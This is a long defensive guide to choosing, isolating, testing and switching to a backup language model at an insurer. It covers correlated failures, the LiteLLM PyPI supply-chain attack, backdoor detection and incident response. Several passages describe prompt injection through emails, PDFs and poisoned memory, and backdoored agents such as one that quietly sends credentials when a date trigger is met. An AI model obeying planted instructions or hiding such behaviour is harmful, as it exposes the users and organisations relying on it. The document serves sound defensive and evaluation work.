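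It would be convenient to know which models make different mistakes without testing every pair. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how well the answers compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x and C(xy) the compressed size of two texts joined together, the distance between them is

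(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose two texts each compress to 10 kilobytes. If they compress to 11 kilobytes together, they share many patterns and the distance is 0.1. If they compress to 19 kilobytes together, the distance is 0.9. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the texts and measured them again to correct for how often each character appeared, so that only differences in the order of the text counted.

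Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer mistakes on ten benchmarks. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the partial rank association between writing distance and shared mistakes was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122). The association was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the individual intervals excluded zero on only four. Similarity in the meaning of the answers did not help predict shared mistakes, as the most and least similar pairs by meaning had almost the same overlap in their mistakes.

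An association of −0.216 is weak. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so writing distance accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in rank that the other factors leave unexplained. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether choosing distant models makes a group more reliable. Their method needs only ordinary answers, so an organisation could easily use it to shorten a long list of candidates, but it is too imprecise to choose between the last two.

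All of these experiments measured ordinary mistakes, which may not predict whether two models are vulnerable to the same attacks. A model misreads a policy because the wording is difficult, but an email with a hidden instruction may be easy to understand. Two models could therefore misread the same policies while only one follows the hidden instruction. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured shared vulnerability to attack directly, but only in larger pools of models, so the insurer still has to test its own pair.

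### Ruling out close relatives

Before testing, the insurer can remove candidates that are obviously too similar to its primary model. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share, four of which apply directly to choosing between models.

| What to compare | What to find out | Possible result of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did both models learn from the same public text or bought-in data? | Both learn the same errors or the same poisoned documents |
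| Ancestry | Do they come from the same base model, or did both learn from the same teacher? | They make nearly identical mistakes, and attacks transfer between them |
| Training method and supplier | Did the developers use the same safety training and the same tests? | They refuse the same work and have similar habits |
| Surrounding software | Will both use the same instructions, documents and tools? | One planted instruction or wrong setting affects both |

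Choosing another supplier addresses the third row and part of the second. It does little about training data, because suppliers train on overlapping public text. As an example of the effect, Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62 percent of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

The insurer can first check which base model each candidate was built from, because developers of open-weight models often name it in their documentation. If the primary is a fine-tuned Qwen model, another company's fine-tuned Qwen model is a poor candidate. Training data is harder to compare because most large developers publish little about it, so a lack of known overlap is weak evidence that two models will fail differently, as in the case of the Google and Writer models.

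The other two items on Ghanem's list concern how a system checks its work and what it checks against. They are a reason to consider fixed rules, such as allowing payments only to the bank account named in the policy. According to Ghanem, such rules are independent of the model but lack coverage, because they catch only the faults their designers had in mind.

Ghanem's article makes an argument and proposes tests, but reports no new experiment. Ghanem hypothesises that measured overlap in data, ancestry and training predicts shared failures better than the supplier's name does, but this has yet to be tested. The comparison on paper can therefore rule out related models, but it cannot show that the remaining candidates are independent.

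### Testing the remaining candidates

The insurer should test each candidate on the insurer's ordinary work and on hostile inputs, and keep the two sets of results separate. For the ordinary test, it can run the primary model and each candidate on past claims for which staff know the right answer, and record which claims each model fails on. Each model's total number of failures does not show how many they share.

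The hostile set should include attacks that a tester has adapted until they work on the primary. If an attack forces the insurer to switch, the backup will probably face that attack or a similar one. The set should also include attacks written without either model in mind. Ghanem recommends something similar for a pair of systems, one that writes code and one that checks it. The tester measures the checker's usual miss rate on flaws that the code-writing system did not produce, so that the baseline does not mix the two systems' weaknesses.

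Estimating a(x) and b(x) takes more than one run per input. Tieman and Markou ran every benchmark question five times on each model and compared every run of one model with every run of the other, which gave up to 25 comparisons per question. The insurer can do the same with its hostile emails. It should run them against test copies of its mailboxes and payment systems, so that a successful attack does no damage.

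Someone then has to decide which runs failed. A third model can mark the results, but models tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. When Goel's team used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the marker, it marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a much larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. For hostile inputs, the insurer can usually avoid this problem by checking the software's records for the forbidden action, such as an email to the attacker's address.

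All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 hostile inputs and counts one result for each. The primary model fails on 100 of them. The insurer has two candidates for the backup, B and C.

| | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on all 1,000 inputs | 80 | 150 |
| Failures shared with the primary | 40 | 15 |
| Shared failures if independent | 8 | 15 |
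| Coincident-failure ratio | 5 | 1 |
| Failure rate on the 100 inputs that beat the primary | 40% | 15% |
| Failure rate on the other 900 inputs | 4.4% | 15% |

The ratio is 0.04 / (0.10 × 0.08) = 5 for B and 0.015 / (0.10 × 0.15) = 1 for C. B is the stronger model overall, failing about half as often as C. But when an attacker's input has just made the primary fail, B has a 40 percent chance of failing on the same input, compared with 15 percent for C, so C is the better backup against those attacks.

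The choice depends on what the attacker sends after the switch. Let w be the share of hostile inputs that would also have beaten the primary. C fails on 15 percent whatever w is. B's failure rate is

0.40w + 0.044(1 − w)

This equals 15 percent when w is about 0.30. C is safer if more than 30 percent of the hostile inputs after the switch are of the kind that beat the primary. During a simple outage, the mail would contain its usual mixture, so the insurer has no reason to expect that many, and B is safer.

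The ratio alone could mislead the insurer. A candidate that fails on 60 percent of all hostile inputs, independently of the primary, has a ratio of 1 but also fails on 60 percent of the inputs where the primary fails. The highest possible ratio also depends on how often the models fail. Two models that fail on exactly the same half of the inputs have a ratio of 2, while two that fail on exactly the same 1 percent have a ratio of 100. For choosing a backup, the candidate's failure rate on inputs where the primary fails is more useful, and it equals the ratio multiplied by the candidate's overall failure rate.

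With 100 inputs that beat the primary, the 95 percent interval is about 31 to 50 percent for B and 9 to 23 percent for C. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But this calculation assumes 100 separate attacks. If the tester wrote ten attacks and reworded each one ten times, the real uncertainty is much larger, because all versions of an attack may succeed or fail together.

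B's failure rate is harder to measure when few attacks succeed against the primary. If only 10 inputs succeed and B fails on 4 of those, its failure rate is still 40 percent, but the confidence interval runs from about 17 to 69 percent. At the 0.5 percent success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's second competition, a tester would need about 20,000 attempts to collect 100 successes. Few organisations can run that many, so they may have to start from attacks that specialists have already found and accept a rough estimate.

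An average can also hide a shared weakness. Suppose 20 of the 100 inputs that beat the primary were PDF files with hidden instructions, and all 15 of C's shared failures were among them. C then fails on 75 percent of those PDFs and on none of the other 80 inputs. An attacker who uses PDFs would probably beat both models. Ghanem therefore recommends a separate ratio, with its margin of error, for each kind of fault. The insurer could group its attacks by how they reach the model and what they are meant to make it do.

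Any change to either model can change the result, so the insurer has to repeat the test when a supplier releases a new version or puts a different model behind the same name. Ghanem also advises keeping the test inputs secret and changing them from time to time. An attacker who had the list could look for something it does not cover.

### Standby, either model, or both

The same two models can give very different protection depending on how the insurer combines them. It could keep the backup on standby, let both models read every message and carry out what either one proposes, or act only when both agree. With both models reading everything, the probability that at least one fails is

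P(either fails) = P(primary fails) + P(backup fails) − P(both fail)

For B this is 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 percent. The table also includes an arrangement in which the insurer divides its mail equally between the models, so each message goes to only one.

| Arrangement | Hostile inputs that succeed with B | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Standby, before the switch | 10% | 10% |
| Each message goes to one of the two models | 9% | 12.5% |
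| Either model can act | 14% | 23.5% |
| Both models must agree | 4% | 1.5% |

Letting either model act is worse than using the primary alone, because the attacker can try both and needs only one to fail. This can happen by accident, for example if the insurer connects a second assistant to the same inbox and lets both send email. Dividing the mail between the models makes a single malicious email less likely to succeed, but an attacker who sends the same email several times will eventually reach both.

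A standby does nothing to prevent the attack until the organisation switches to it. If the primary fails on 10 percent of hostile emails and ten different ones arrive before anyone notices, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The choice between B and C affects only the emails that arrive after the switch.

Requiring models to agree gives the best protection while the attack is still unknown. Engineers used this arrangement long before language models. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. The system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs for signals and traffic control in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

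Both systems had something safe to do when the programs disagreed. The A310 could continue its flight using backup procedures, and a train can wait at a red signal. Similarly, if two models disagree about an automatic claim payment, the payment can wait for a person. But if responders analysing logs during a break-in had to wait for two models to agree on every step, they could lose the speed that made them want AI.

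The agreement rule also delays honest customers. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 5 percent of valid small claims. If those errors are independent, together the models reject 9.75 percent of valid small claims, which then wait for a person. If both models reject the same 5 percent, only 5 percent wait. Similar models therefore delay fewer honest customers, but they are less safe against attack. An outage at either supplier also stops automatic payments until staff take over or someone relaxes the rule.

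To use the rule, the insurer has to define agreement precisely. For a payment, it can require the same recipient and amount. For a summary, two good answers may use different words, so software cannot simply compare the text. The 4 percent figure for B counts every hostile input on which both models fail, even if one would delete an email and the other would forward it. The rule would block both of those actions, so the share of hostile inputs that get past it could be lower than 4 percent.

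The two models also need to reach their answers separately. Ghanem warns that a human reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. The same could happen to a second model that receives the first model's answer along with the claim. An attacker might also get the first model to put instructions for the second in its answer. The software should give each model the original claim and compare their proposed payments afterwards.

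Adding a third model and taking the majority would reduce delays, because one mistaken rejection could no longer block a payment. But a bad payment would then go through if any two models wrongly approved it. The experiments with programs and the test on Colombian law show how often models share mistakes. For payments, it is safer to use two models, require both to agree, and send every disagreement to a person.

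### Weighing difference against capability

A candidate that fails differently may still be too weak for the job. Suppose the primary makes a mistake on 5 percent of ordinary claims. One candidate also fails on 5 percent, with a coincident-failure ratio of 6, so both models fail on 0.05 × 0.05 × 6 = 1.5 percent of claims. Another candidate fails on 20 percent, with a ratio of 2, so both fail on 2 percent. The first candidate is more like the primary but shares fewer failures with it. It would also make a quarter as many mistakes as the second when working alone during an outage.

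The insurer should expect to face this choice, because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that better models tend to make more similar mistakes. A more accurate backup is often worth the extra similarity when the concern is ordinary errors, but difference can matter more against attacks, because an attacker who finds one email that works can keep sending it.

If the backup has to run on the insurer's own machines, it has to be an open-weight model. How far these models trail the best hosted ones depends on the task and the version. In Z.ai's published results, GLM-5.3 came close to Fable 5, while the older GLM-5.2 was far behind. An insurer that stored GLM-5.2 and never reviewed the choice could have a much weaker backup than necessary. The newer version would still have to go through the same tests as any other new candidate.

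Good results on professional work also do not show that a model resists attacks. The insurer could find an open-weight model that summarises claims as well as its primary model but still follows the instructions in most of the hostile emails that worked on the primary.

An organisation can set a minimum accuracy for each task, drop the candidates that fall below it, and choose among the rest according to the event the backup is for. C is the better choice against an attack that has beaten the primary, if its summaries are good enough, while B is better for an outage. An insurer that can afford to keep testing three models could prepare both B and C, provided the person who orders the switch knows when to use each.

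## Keeping the backup unexposed and ready to run

Candidate C withstands most of the attacks that beat the insurer's primary model, but an attacker who steals its access key or alters the gateway in front of both models does not need to fool it. The insurer therefore has to find out what the two models share and separate as much of it as the task justifies. It also has to keep testing a backup it may never need, and those tests can bring back some of the exposure that separation removed.

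### What the two models may share

| Shared path | How sharing defeats the backup | Separation and its cost | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Malicious code in it can read or change requests to both models | A small program that calls the backup directly, which someone has to maintain | Switch off the gateway and send the backup a request |
| Access keys | A thief gets both keys, and replacing them interrupts both models | A separate account and key, with another bill and login to manage | Search the primary's machines for the backup's key |
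| Cloud region | One outage stops both | Another region or cloud company, with a second setup to learn | Ask each supplier whose data centres it uses, since competitors can rent from each other |
| Tool connections | A hostile tool works for whichever model calls it | A short list of approved tools for the backup, which can then do fewer jobs | Compare the tools and versions that each model can call |
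| Stored memory | Copying the memory copies any instructions an attacker left there | An empty memory or an old copy, so the backup lacks recent context | Compare the memory with a dated copy and read what is new |
| Retrieved documents | A planted document reaches both models | A dated, read-only copy, which may contain outdated policies | Put a harmless marked document in the live collection and confirm that the backup cannot find it |
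| System instructions | Anyone who changes the shared text changes both models' behaviour | A separate version for each model, so staff make every change twice | Compare the text in use with the approved version |
| Software packages | Both install the same malicious release | Fixed versions and different update days, so some improvements arrive late | Compare the packages installed on each machine |
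| Administrators' accounts | One stolen login lets an attacker alter or delete both | A separate login with its own security key | Disable the primary's administrator logins and try to start the backup |

Staff should run these checks on the working system, because a diagram will not show a key that somebody copied to the wrong machine.

Separate keys and logins take little effort to set up and block a very common route of attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations share between agents or never change. The insurer can also leave the backup's access to the claims database switched off until the backup is needed.

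Documents and memory are harder to separate because an old copy makes the backup less useful. One compromise is to save a copy every night and keep the last 30, so staff can choose one from before the attack. An intruder must not be able to alter those copies. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from government cyber agencies, recommends immutable storage, where nobody can change data once it is written.

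The inbox is the only path that the insurer cannot keep separate for long, so the backup has to rely on its own resistance to hostile mail.

### The attack on the LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index that Python programmers install software from. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, which discovered the attack, describe what the software did. Version 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and the files where developers often keep API keys, and sent them to the attacker. In a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together, it tried to read every stored secret and install itself on every machine.

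If the insurer had installed this version, the attacker would have obtained both suppliers' keys from its gateway. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine. The insurer would have had to cut off both models at once, although nobody had attacked either model. A self-run backup in the same cluster would also have been exposed. A backup could have kept running if it was outside the cluster and its key had never been on the gateway's machine.

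FutureSearch unintentionally installed the malicious version of LiteLLM through a tool plugin in Cursor that depended on it. A bug then made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

LiteLLM's maintainers and PyPI disagree about how long the packages were available. The maintainers say about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first complaint. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time down into stages. The difference matters when checking installation records, because a machine that installed LiteLLM at noon UTC would look safe if the packages had been up for only 40 minutes. Despite their shorter estimate, the maintainers tell users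 to check any installation made before 16:00 UTC.

Early reports also understated the number of downloads. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave more than 40,000, and PyPI later counted more than 119,000. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one automated system may download the same package many times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest.

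LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases. Their system did not fix the scanner's version, and the scanner ran in the same environment as the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The maintainers say their official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, was safe because it used fixed versions. But the credentials for publishing Docker images were also in that environment, so the attacker might have been able to replace the image too.

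Organisations that stayed on the versions LiteLLM presented as safe after the March attack were open to the next one. In April LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checks keys, and within days attackers were using it to read gateways' databases, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. OSV's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), covers every version from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. That range includes 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had checked and declared clean after the March attack, and 1.83.0, which it released as a safe replacement.

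PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package. (A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash.) PyPI also suggests waiting before installing a new release, for example for three days, which would have been more than enough in March. Security fixes should skip the wait, so an organisation also needs to scan for known flaws. The insurer could update the backup's software a week after the primary's, except for security fixes.

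### Vetting a self-run model

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in the middle of an investigation. In a commentary for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee recommends testing a backup model before it is needed: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The exception process here is asking a supplier to lift its filters during a break-in, which Lee considers no substitute for a model that already works.

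*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows what vetting can involve. CAISI, which evaluates AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2's parameters from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It used the 8-bit version, which Z.ai appears to serve to customers, and reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test. An organisation can cheaply check its own backup against published results in the same way, and this should catch a damaged file or a wrong setting before either weakens the backup.

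The insurer should download the model from the developer's own account and compare the files' hashes with the ones the developer publishes. This check can miss malicious files. In the LiteLLM attack, they were on the genuine index under the genuine project name, so a hash published beside them would have matched. Checking for a signature made with a key that the thief did not have would have revealed the fraud, and LiteLLM now signs its Docker images. If a model's developer offers no signature, the insurer can look for the hash in a second place and record it on the day of the download. Even a valid signature shows only who released the file, and the developer may have released a harmful model.

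Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that model files can also carry ordinary malware that runs when a program loads them. The insurer should therefore first load the model on a machine with no network connection. It can then keep an offline copy of the parameters, settings, instructions and the exact software that ran the model. The parameters alone may not be enough, because a later version of the software could handle them differently.

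For the refusal test, staff should use logs from one of the insurer's own closed cases and the requests they would type during a real incident. CAISI's results suggest that the wording of a request affects whether a model refuses it. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits without any stated bad intent. The model might therefore refuse a responder who pastes in an attacker's commands with no explanation, but help a colleague who gives a fuller request. Using a closed case also lets staff check whether the model finds the passwords that the intruder is known to have stolen.

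The test for hostile behaviour covers what the model does when it reads an attacker's text. CAISI placed attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and recorded whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. None of 31 publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to adapt attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The adapted attacks covered only one task and one entry point, so the insurer would still have to test the model with its own hostile emails.

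### Backdoors that tests can miss

No current test can show that a model has no backdoor. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, is among the more practical attempts to detect backdoors. Poisoned models tend to reproduce pieces of the data used to poison them. The scanner draws out these pieces and looks for phrases that dominate the model's attention and make its answers unusually predictable.

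According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 percent. The backdoors in the poisoned models all produced a fixed output. The largest models had 14 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2 has about 53 times as many. The analysis concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model, and Microsoft recommends it only as one defence among several.

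*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did much worse when the attacker had trained the backdoor into the model more heavily or more lightly than usual. Microsoft reports that incomplete or altered triggers often set off a backdoor, which would give testers some chance of finding one by luck. But in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search on a poisoned Llama 2 model found phrases very close to the trigger, such as "deploy", and none of them set off the backdoor.

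A trigger can also be an ordinary circumstance. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that its creators altered to send credentials to an attacker, while doing its job normally, if the date in its instructions is in 2026. A tester who set the date to 2025 would find nothing wrong. The insurer should therefore vary the date, language and available tools in its tests, and read the record of tool calls as well as the answers. It can't test every combination, so it should also limit the damage by blocking all outgoing connections from the machine except those the task needs. The agent in *SilentCall* could then still try to send the credentials, but they would probably not leave the machine.

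### The dispute over Chinese models

Any developer's model could have a backdoor, but much of the argument is about Chinese models, partly because they are among the strongest open-weight models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026.

In a 2025 report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to hijacking than leading American ones. The report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). CAISI separately found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Critics can also point out that a government might press a developer to plant a backdoor that a buyer could not reliably find.

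However, a model on the insurer's own machines sends nothing to its developer if those machines block the connection. Chinese models also differ so widely in their resistance to attack that a developer's nationality is a poor substitute for a test. In *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards*, the security company F5 scored GLM-5.2 at 46.58 for resistance to attack, compared with 81.13 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, 73.80 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. CAISI, which has no obvious motive to flatter GLM-5.2, found it fairly hard to hijack. F5's score includes attempts by users to get forbidden answers, which CAISI tested separately, so the two results may not conflict.

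A model's country of origin can still matter for some uses. Some customers or regulators may forbid Chinese models, and a hidden behaviour could do lasting harm in a system that makes payments. Origin matters less for reading logs on a machine that cannot reach the internet. A backdoor could still make the model overlook an intruder, so responders should check its main findings. A Chinese model can also add protection against political decisions, because a ban on Chinese models and an order like the one that stopped Fable 5 would affect different models.

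### Keeping an isolated model ready

Keeping the backup away from live mail protects it from attacks, but it also means that daily work doesn't continuously test it. The backup's key may expire, its instructions may fall behind the primary's, and better models may appear. For example, in CAISI's evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on a test of exploit development, and Kimi K3 later scored 32 percent.

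The insurer can avoid part of this conflict, because reading a hostile email doesn't change a model's parameters. The damage lasts only if the email gets the model to write to its memory or use a tool, or if the email exploits a flaw in the surrounding software. The insurer can therefore test a copy of a self-run backup, then delete the copy and its memory, leaving the stored original untouched. With a hosted backup, it can use separate accounts for tests and emergencies.

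The insurer could test the backup realistically on recorded mail. It could take letters at least 30 days old, remove those that staff have since identified as attacks, and run the rest through the backup with no tools connected. The delay gives people time to discover an attack, as PyPI's three-day delay does for software. Some attacks may remain undiscovered, and customers' details need the same protection as in daily work.

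Invented letters avoid both problems and are cheap enough to send every hour. However, they tend to be tidier than real mail, so a backup can pass tests that use them and still do poorly on a photograph of a handwritten claim.

Neither method shows whether staff can sign in, connect the tools and find the instructions under pressure. To test that, the insurer needs a short exercise in which the backup does live work while a person approves each action. If one letter in 50,000 contained an attack and each exercise lasted an hour and covered 500 letters, four exercises a year would have about a 4 percent chance of including an attack. A backup that handled 500 letters an hour for 2,000 hours a year would receive about 20 attacks. After each exercise, staff should delete the copy they used and replace its keys.

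### Instructions that suit only one model

Staff may spend months refining instructions for the primary model, but those instructions may work poorly on the backup. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* explains that models differ in how they mark the parts of a conversation, treat developers' instructions and format answers, and in their default settings. Even a small difference in format can stop the software that reads the answers from working.

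Security instructions can lose most of their effect when moved to another model. *AEGIS* (2025) tuned an instruction on GPT-4.1-mini over eight rounds to detect prompt injection, then gave it unchanged to three other models.

| Model | Attacks detected before tuning | Attacks detected after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
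| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |

The tuning helped every model, but an organisation that moved from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1-nano would have seen its detection rate fall from 84 percent of attacks to 15 percent. The instruction worked far better on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash than on nano, even though nano comes from the same company as mini. Part of the gap is probably because the smaller models are less capable, and all four models are now old.

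In other studies the loss was usually small. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned instructions between models, and accuracy on a reasoning test fell by an average of 1.4 percent. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that the rates at which GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models kept to their instructions under pressure differed by at most 3.3 percentage points. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without Z.ai's recommended instructions.

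It is hard to predict when a prompt made for one model will fail badly on another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), chess-puzzle instructions tuned on one model improved the performance of all seven others, but those tuned on a different model made five others worse. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts as far as possible for each model. The shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one made for a Qwen model failed on all five others.

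The insurer should therefore keep a separate version of its instructions for each model and test the backup with the version written for it. It should use ordinary software to enforce limits that must apply to both models, such as the largest payment allowed without approval.

### A schedule of tests

Suppose the backup is candidate C. It summarised 95 percent of ordinary claims correctly when the insurer accepted it, and it failed on 15 of the 100 attacks that had beaten the primary. The insurer also keeps a self-run model for reading logs. Each organisation would set its own pass marks, but the insurer's schedule might look like this.

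| When | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | Ten invented letters, sent by the route that the backup would use in an emergency | Ten correct answers in the right format within a minute |
| Every month | 200 recorded claims | At least 184 correct summaries |
| Every month | 20 log excerpts from past break-ins, on the self-run model | No refusals, and the model finds every stolen password |
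| Every three months, and after any change to the model, instructions or tools | The 100 attacks | At most 22 lead the model to attempt the forbidden action, and other software blocks every attempt |
| Every three months | A one-hour exercise with the primary, its gateway and its administrator logins switched off | Whoever is on duty gets the backup working within the task's time limit |
| Every six months | Restoring the offline copy of the self-run model to a clean machine | The hashes match, and the model repeats its earlier test results |

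The mark of 184 allows for chance. A model that is still right 95 percent of the time would average 190 out of 200 and would score below 184 in about one month in 42. If its accuracy had fallen to 90 percent, it would fail the test about four times in five. A mark of 190 would detect more real declines, but a model that was still 95 percent accurate would fail in roughly four months out of ten, and staff would soon stop taking failures seriously. The mark of 22 attacks allows for chance in the same way. The insurer should replace some of the claims and attacks each time, or staff may end up tuning the instructions to the test.

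The hourly letters are meant to catch sudden faults, such as an expired key, an unpaid bill or a retired model name. Without them, nobody would notice these faults while the primary was working. A team that counted on OpenAI's models in Cursor could lose its backup unnoticed in the same way. The test itself can also stop running, so the alarm should sound when a result fails to arrive as well as when an answer is wrong. The alarm should reach staff by a route that does not depend on the primary or its gateway, such as a text message.

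After a failed test, the insurer should treat the task as having no backup until someone has fixed the fault and repeated the test. Meanwhile, staff need to be able to do the work by hand. In the SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, Lee compares investigating a break-in without AI to riding an ordinary bicycle instead of an electric one. For Hugging Face, the difference was about one day with AI against three or four without it, so an insurer whose log-reading model has failed its monthly test should plan for three or four days.

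## Switching to the backup during an incident

A backup that has passed all its tests can still make an incident worse. If staff connect it before they know the cause, they may give an attacker a second model to work with. If they copy the primary's memory into it, they may copy the attack too. The insurer therefore needs a fixed order of steps that a tired person can follow at three in the morning:

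1. Detect the fault and note the time.
2. Remove the affected agents' permission to act, and pause automatic failover.
3. Copy the evidence and find the cause.
4. Decide whether changing models would help.
5. Start the backup from clean material.
6. Watch its work closely.
7. Return to the primary once it meets set conditions.

In a plain outage, software can go straight from detecting the fault to starting the backup. The full list is for cases where someone may have tampered with the model or its surroundings.

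### Detecting the fault and limiting the damage

Unlike an outage, a hijacked model often produces no error messages. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of an attacker who gets a chatbot to reveal another user's data. On the network, that exchange looks like any other successful request. The insurer therefore has to monitor its agents for suspicious actions, such as emailing an address that isn't in any policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the agent's logs can look legitimate, and they recommend comparing agents' reports with separate system logs.

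The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises responders to classify the incident, judge its severity, and then choose how to contain it. Its questions on severity include whether sensitive data got out, whether the assistant changed any records, and whether the system is down or stuck in a loop.

Some containment should start without human approval. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A false alarm does little harm, because staff can restore the permissions within minutes. The insurer should first remove permission to send email, make payments, delete files and write to shared memory. It should do this in the mail and payment systems themselves, since a hijacked model may not follow an instruction to stop.

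The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project of the standards body OASIS, recommends copying the evidence before containing the incident. Taken literally, that would let the agents keep leaking data while staff made copies. The insurer can instead remove the agents' permissions at once, because this destroys very little evidence. It can then copy the memory, the document database and the logs before resetting anything, since resetting the memory can destroy the best evidence.

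### Finding out whether the fault is in the model or in its input

Switching to the backup solves the problem if the main model has a weakness that the backup lacks, but not if the main model received material that would also mislead the backup. The most important question is therefore which of these has happened.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce an attack to check that a repair has worked. Reproducing it before the repair, on both the main and backup models, also helps to locate the fault. Staff set up an isolated copy of the system in which the email tool records attempted emails without sending them. They then replay the suspect input, such as a strange message or the claim an agent was handling when it misbehaved. They run it twice on each model, once with the stored memory and documents from the time of the incident and once without them.

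| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The primary misbehaves with or without the stored material, and the backup never does | A weakness in the primary that the backup does not share | Change models |
| Both misbehave with or without the stored material | The input works on both models | Remove the input and keep permissions off, because changing models will not help |
| Both misbehave only with the stored material | Poisoned memory or documents | Restore a clean copy, after which the primary may be usable |
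| Neither misbehaves | A stolen key, a bad tool, a compromised gateway, or a failure too rare to appear in the test | Keep permissions off and examine the surrounding software |

If the primary model misbehaves only with the old memory and the backup never misbehaves, the insurer needs to clean the memory whichever model it uses. It can find out whether the memory or the documents contain the hostile text by replaying the input with each alone.

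Because a model's responses vary, one run of each combination is not enough. If a hostile message works 5 percent of the time, there is about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 runs will miss it. If 40 agents each read that message once, and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one obeys it is 87 percent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Twenty clean runs are consistent with a success rate as high as 14 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs. Staff should therefore delete a known hostile message even if the backup has ignored it in every test.

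The copy should have the same date, tools and model version as the live system, because any of these could be part of a backdoor's trigger. Staff should also record refusals separately, because if a hosted model's filter blocks the replay, they still don't know how the model would respond to the same text in ordinary mail.

### When changing models helps

| Event | Effect of changing models | What else to do |
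|---|---|---|
| Outage | Helps if the backup does not depend on the failed service | Retry briefly, then switch |
| Supplier withdrawal | Helps if the decision does not cover the backup | Look for old model names in settings and plan for a long absence |
| Refusal | Helps if the backup accepts the work, but a second hosted model may refuse it too | Move only the refused job |
| Injection that works on the primary | Helps if the backup resists it, and otherwise does nothing | Delete the message and search for copies |
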